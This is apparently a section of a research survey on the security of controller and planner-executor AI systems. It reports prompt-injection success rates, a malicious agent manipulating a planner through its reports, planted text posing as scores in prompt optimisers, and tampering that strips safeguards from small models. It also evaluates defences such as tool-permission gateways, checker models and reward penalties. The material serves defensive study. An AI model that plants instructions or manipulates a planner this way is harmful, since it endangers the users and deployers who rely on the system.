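*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests the system that most resembles a controller and a closed model. A planner divides a user's request into subtasks, and an executor carries them out with tools in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office work. The researchers planted instructions at different points while the system worked on 84 ordinary tasks. The table shows how often the system then carried out the attacker's harmful action.

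| Where the planted text entered | Equivalent in a controller system | GPT-5 mini and nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's first input | Task and documents | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Planner's message to the executor | Guidance | 60.6% | 85.4% |
| Executor's report to the planner | Feedback | 76.1% | 77.9% |

Text that reached the planner first did the most damage, probably because a corrupted plan affects every later step. When Dong and colleagues instead altered one model's standing instructions, attacks on the GPT system succeeded more often through the planner (84.4%) than through the executor (70.9%), but with Gemini both rates were about 85%.

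These rates are a poor estimate of the risk to a real controller. The attacker could write directly into messages between the two models, which takes more access than planting a line on a web page, and the system had no defences. It also used general-purpose models behind an API for both roles. A small controller might be worse at recognising a planted instruction, but it might be less likely to pass one on, since training can narrow what it writes, as with the controller whose advice was mostly about the length of a review.

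Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, studied corrupted feedback. They built 14 tasks that need a new plan partway through, for example because a document reader is broken, and made one of the agents carrying out the plan malicious. This agent used its reports to try to manipulate the planner into changing the plan for the attacker's benefit. Magentic-One, which has no defences against this, blocked 35.0% of attacks when it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and 47.8% on GPT-5.6 Terra.

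The household controller also rewrites its plan after reading error messages from a simulator. This feedback is safer as long as the deployer runs the simulator and the messages don't quote outside text. A coding controller is more exposed because the text it reads after every five steps can include files that strangers wrote.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) examines a planning system for several robots that share a space. The models that plan, choose actions and judge whether a subtask is complete all read the same context, which includes the robots' observations. A planted sign that one robot sees could therefore influence both the plan for the others and the model that checks the result. A deployer who adds a checker to a controller system should give the checker a separate input.

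### Tampered scores

Zhao and colleagues studied prompt optimisers, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a closed model's instructions to improve its score. They used GPT-4.1 in both roles and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. The table gives the highest rate in 50 rounds of rewriting minus the rate at the start.

| Training conditions | Change in harmful compliance |
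|---|---|
| Harmful requests, scored for helpfulness | −0.02 |
| Harmful requests, scored for correctness | +0.18 |
| Harmful requests with planted text that imitates a score | +0.23 |
| The same, with the boundaries of each request marked | +0.07 |
| Mostly harmless requests, with the planted text in 10% | +0.10 |
| Score replaced by one that rewards harm | +0.48 |

Taking the worst of 50 rounds exaggerates small changes, since random variation can only push the figure up. The largest increases are too big to dismiss as random variation.

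Like a controller, a prompt optimiser changes the closed model's behaviour through text alone and learns from scores. But it reads the scores as text, so an attacker can plant text that looks like a score. In Advisor Models and ExecTune, the score enters the training calculation as a number, which a sentence in a customer's request cannot replace. Such a sentence could still mislead a language model that assigns the score. ExecTune's reward relies partly on such a model, and Asawa and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to decide whether reviews matched a reading level. An attacker who controlled the scoring program could corrupt either method directly.

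The correctness result matters even without an attacker. The helpfulness score apparently gave some credit for harmlessness, so the optimiser added safety instructions that nobody had asked for. Scoring only correctness removed that incentive. The effect on an ordinary deployer is probably much smaller, because all the training requests in this test were harmful, and a controller trained on tax returns, for example, will rarely receive a harmful request.

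The average helpfulness score was 0.57 under the planted-text attack and 0.61 in the clean run. A deployer could treat such a drop as a warning, though a difference of 0.04 is easy to miss. Zhao and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, using several independent scores and investigating when the scores disagree.

### How far the defences have been tested

| Defence | Status | Tested against an attacker? |
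|---|---|---|
| Required plan format, checked by code | Tested on controllers | No, only for task performance |
| Reward that penalises guidance for making results worse | Tested on controllers | No, only for task performance |
| First answer before any advice | Tested on controllers | No, only for task performance |
| Fixed list of failure reports, plan checks and limited tools | Tested in a similar system | Yes, as a combination |
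| Second model that checks each result | Tested in a similar system | Yes |
| Marked boundaries around untrusted text | Tested in a similar system | Yes |
| Refusals and other safeguards in a small open-weight model | Tested in similar models | Yes, against a hostile owner |
| Guidance passed as untrusted text | Only proposed | No |
| Separate check of guidance before it is sent | Only proposed | No |
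| Readable logs | Only proposed | No |
| Verified weights and accompanying files | Only proposed | No |

### Formats that code can check

Ordinary code doesn't follow instructions in the text it checks, so the rules it enforces hold however persuasive the planted text is. ExecTune's parser checks that the strategy has opening and closing markers, isn't empty and stays within a length limit. Lingam and colleagues mention stricter options, such as requiring numbered steps or a fixed data structure. These checks cover the strategy's form but not its content.

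Mallick and colleagues also restrict the content. When an agent in their system fails, it must tell the planner why by choosing one or more of 12 conditions, such as "information not found" or "input artifact absent", instead of writing its own explanation. This allows 4,095 combinations, none of which can carry a new instruction. The planner then repairs the plan using any of seven permitted operations, such as repeating a step, giving it to another agent or adding a new one.

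The same idea would work for the household planner. The simulator could report "object not found" or "command not recognised" from a fixed list, and the controller could build its plan from a short list of actions and objects. Tax advice is harder to restrict, because its value lies in explaining which rule applies to a particular taxpayer. A deployer could restrict only the feedback, but would then need another way to protect the advice.

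### Limits on tools

The system in *Kaer* also checks what each step may do. If $C_j$ is the set of tools that step $j$ requests, $C_A$ the set its agent offers and $C_T$ the set the user has approved for the task, the plan is valid only if, for every step,

$$C_j \subseteq C_A \cap C_T$$

A separate program, the gateway, enforces the same limits while the step runs. For example, if the user asks the household system to examine a book and approves only movement and lighting, a plan that also uses the door lock fails the check, regardless of who wrote it or why. The planner can request the extra permission, but only the user can grant it.

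With these measures combined, the system blocked 92.3% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.0% on GPT-5.6 Terra. ControlValve, an earlier defence that fixes the permitted sequences of agents before work starts, blocked 69.8% on Sol and 80.4% on Terra. The new system also finished more ordinary tasks than ControlValve, 64.3% compared with 54.3% on Sol and 65.7% compared with 34.3% on Terra, but it still left about a third unfinished.

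Most of the remaining attacks relied on an agent's false output, which the code does not assess. Mallick and colleagues added a language model to check each result, and the share of attacks blocked rose from 86.6% and 87.0% to 96.8% on both models. (The starting figures differ slightly from the main results and presumably come from separate runs.)

The attacks always came from the same agent, and Mallick and colleagues assume that the planner is honest, so the results are only suggestive for a corrupted controller. The tool limits should still hold, because the code applies them to any plan, but the 92.3% figure can't be assumed to apply. The limits also don't restrict how a plan uses an approved tool. If the user asks the system to let a plumber in at noon, the lock is on the approved list, and the gateway would not block an order to open it at midnight.

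A deployer who copies this design has to prevent the controller from changing the list of permissions. If the controller both reads outside documents and decides which tools the closed model may use, an attacker could use a document to influence that decision.

### Labels, checks and logs

The deployer can also pass guidance to the closed model as untrusted text and set firm limits in a higher-ranked message, as the instruction hierarchy allows. Marked boundaries worked in the prompt optimiser, which suggests that labels can help, but there they exposed text disguised as a score. A bad plan in a block labelled "plan" is correctly labelled, so the closed model still has to evaluate its content.

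Dong and colleagues recommend vetting the messages between planner and executor but don't test a way to do it. For a controller, a second model could check whether each step in the guidance serves the user's original request. If the user asked to have a book examined, this check could catch an instruction to unlock the front door, which a filter for obviously harmful content might miss. The checker shouldn't read the documents that the controller read, because the same planted text could mislead both.

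False alarms do less harm here than in the provider's classifiers, because the deployer can drop the guidance and let the closed model work alone. Guidance added about 23 points of accuracy in the GSM8K tests by Lingam and colleagues, so a checker that wrongly dropped a random 2% of the plans would lower overall accuracy by about half a point. For a robot or a payment system, stopping to ask the user may be a better fallback.

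Controllers write in plain language, so a deployer can log the guidance and read it later. In the review experiment of Asawa and colleagues, anyone who knew that Matei wanted ten words could have spotted the untrained controller's mistake. An engineer could check the trained coding controller's brief advice in seconds. But someone would still have to read the guidance, and errors are much harder to recognise when there are 100 users with different preferences. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on groups of agents, notes that an agent that produces nonsense is easier to detect than one that persuades. Logs are most useful after something has gone wrong, when they can show whether the bad instruction first appeared in the controller's input, its guidance or the closed model's output.

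A deployer who downloads weights can compare the file's cryptographic hash with the one the developer published. A match shows that nobody altered the file in transit, but not that the developer was honest. The check should also cover the chat template, configuration and any add-on weights. Testing the controller on ordinary tasks will catch some problems, but it could miss a backdoor triggered by a particular input feature if none of the tests include that feature.

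### ExecTune's reward

ExecTune tries to teach the controller not to write damaging guidance in the first place. Let $R$ be the closed model's score with guidance and $R_0$ its score alone. In simplified form, the controller's reward is

$$\tilde{R} = I\left(R + \beta + \gamma J - \kappa\,[R_0 - R]_+\right)$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the plan is well formed and 0 if it isn't, $\beta$ is a bonus for correct structure, and $J$ is the judge's score, with weight $\gamma$. The last term subtracts $\kappa$ times any loss that the guidance causes. Lingam and colleagues do not publish the three weights, so the table uses invented values: 0.1 for $\beta$, 0.1 for the judge's contribution and 1 for $\kappa$.

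| Closed model alone | Closed model with guidance | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 1.2 |
| Fails | Succeeds | 1.2 |
| Fails | Fails | 0.2 |
| Succeeds | Fails | −0.8 |
| Either | Plan is malformed | 0 |

A malformed plan receives no reward, even when the closed model succeeds. Without this rule, according to Lingam and colleagues, the controller might omit the strategy or hide it in other text and still be rewarded. But a malformed plan receives a higher reward than one that turns a success into a failure, which makes sense if the system discards malformed plans and lets the closed model continue without guidance.

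The penalty is weaker than it looks. Suppose the closed model would certainly succeed alone, but succeeds with probability $p$ when given a plan. The expected reward is then $1.2p - 0.8(1-p)$, which is positive whenever $p$ exceeds 0.4. A plan that ruins the task half the time therefore still scores better than no valid plan. A penalty weight of 5 would raise the threshold to 0.8.

All of this protects task performance. If the household plan examines the book and also unlocks the front door, the task succeeds and the reward is 1.2, the same as for a plan that leaves the door locked. The judge might penalize the extra step, but its criteria are whether the strategy is useful and whether it gives away the answer. A deployer could lower the reward when a plan includes forbidden actions, though nobody appears to have tried this with a controller.

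The reward also applies only during training, so it can't stop a planted instruction that arrives later. It is unknown how much the penalty helps even with performance, because Lingam and colleagues report no run without it. Their summary of the training procedure also refers to a simpler reward that omits the penalty.

### Advice after a first answer

In the three-step version of Advisor Models, the controller comments only after the closed model has drafted an answer. Asawa and colleagues write that this guards against "harmful advice", by which they most likely mean advice that lowers performance, since they discuss the design as a way to make the controller's job easier and improve results on complex tasks. The design did not fully prevent such harm, because GPT-4.1 mini still lost performance in the tax experiment. They did not test it with malicious advice.

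The first answer could be more useful to the deployer's own software, since the closed model writes it before seeing any guidance. In a tax return, guidance may legitimately change the size of the refund, but it should not change the bank account that receives it. The software could compare the returns written before and after guidance, and hold back any in which the account differs. This works only if the first answer is uncorrupted, and it may not be if the closed model has read the same corrupted document. The first answer must also be a draft, because the software can't hold back an action already taken, such as a robot opening a door.

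The extra answer doubles the number of calls to the closed model after deployment, but during training the deployer can store the first answers and reuse them. The coding agent has no such first answer because it receives advice from the start.

### Safeguards inside the controller

A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, and a controller built on that model may keep some of this training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 evaluation, tested how well such safeguards survive tampering in three models with about 1, 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, roughly the size range of the controllers in the steering experiments. One model had safety built into its original training, and another had a "self-destructive" safeguard against harmful retraining. Safeguards built to resist retraining were still brittle against tampering that required no training,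 which substantially increased harmful responses.

These safeguards therefore do little against a hostile owner, who controls everything the model reads and every calculation it makes. Even if a safeguard resisted all tampering, the owner could switch to a different model.

When the deployer is honest and the attacker is an outsider who can only plant text in a document, a controller that refuses to plan something plainly harmful adds a layer of protection before the closed model's own. The deployer does not want to remove this safeguard, and the outsider has far less power than an owner.

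The deployer can weaken this layer by accident. Lingam and colleagues cite research in which models trained to copy another model's outputs could still do the task but lost safeguards, and ExecTune's first stage trains the controller to copy strategies from a stronger model. ExecTune's reward also gives no credit for refusing, because a refusal without a strategy block counts as a malformed plan and earns 0. Maths and coding problems will rarely provoke a refusal, so the reward may do no harm in practice. A deployer can check whether training has weakened the controller's safeguards by giving it the same harmful requests before and after.

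Refusal training also covers only part of what an attacker might want. Unlocking a door is a normal request in a home, so a controller that reliably refuses to help with weapons may still copy an attacker's unlock command into its plan.
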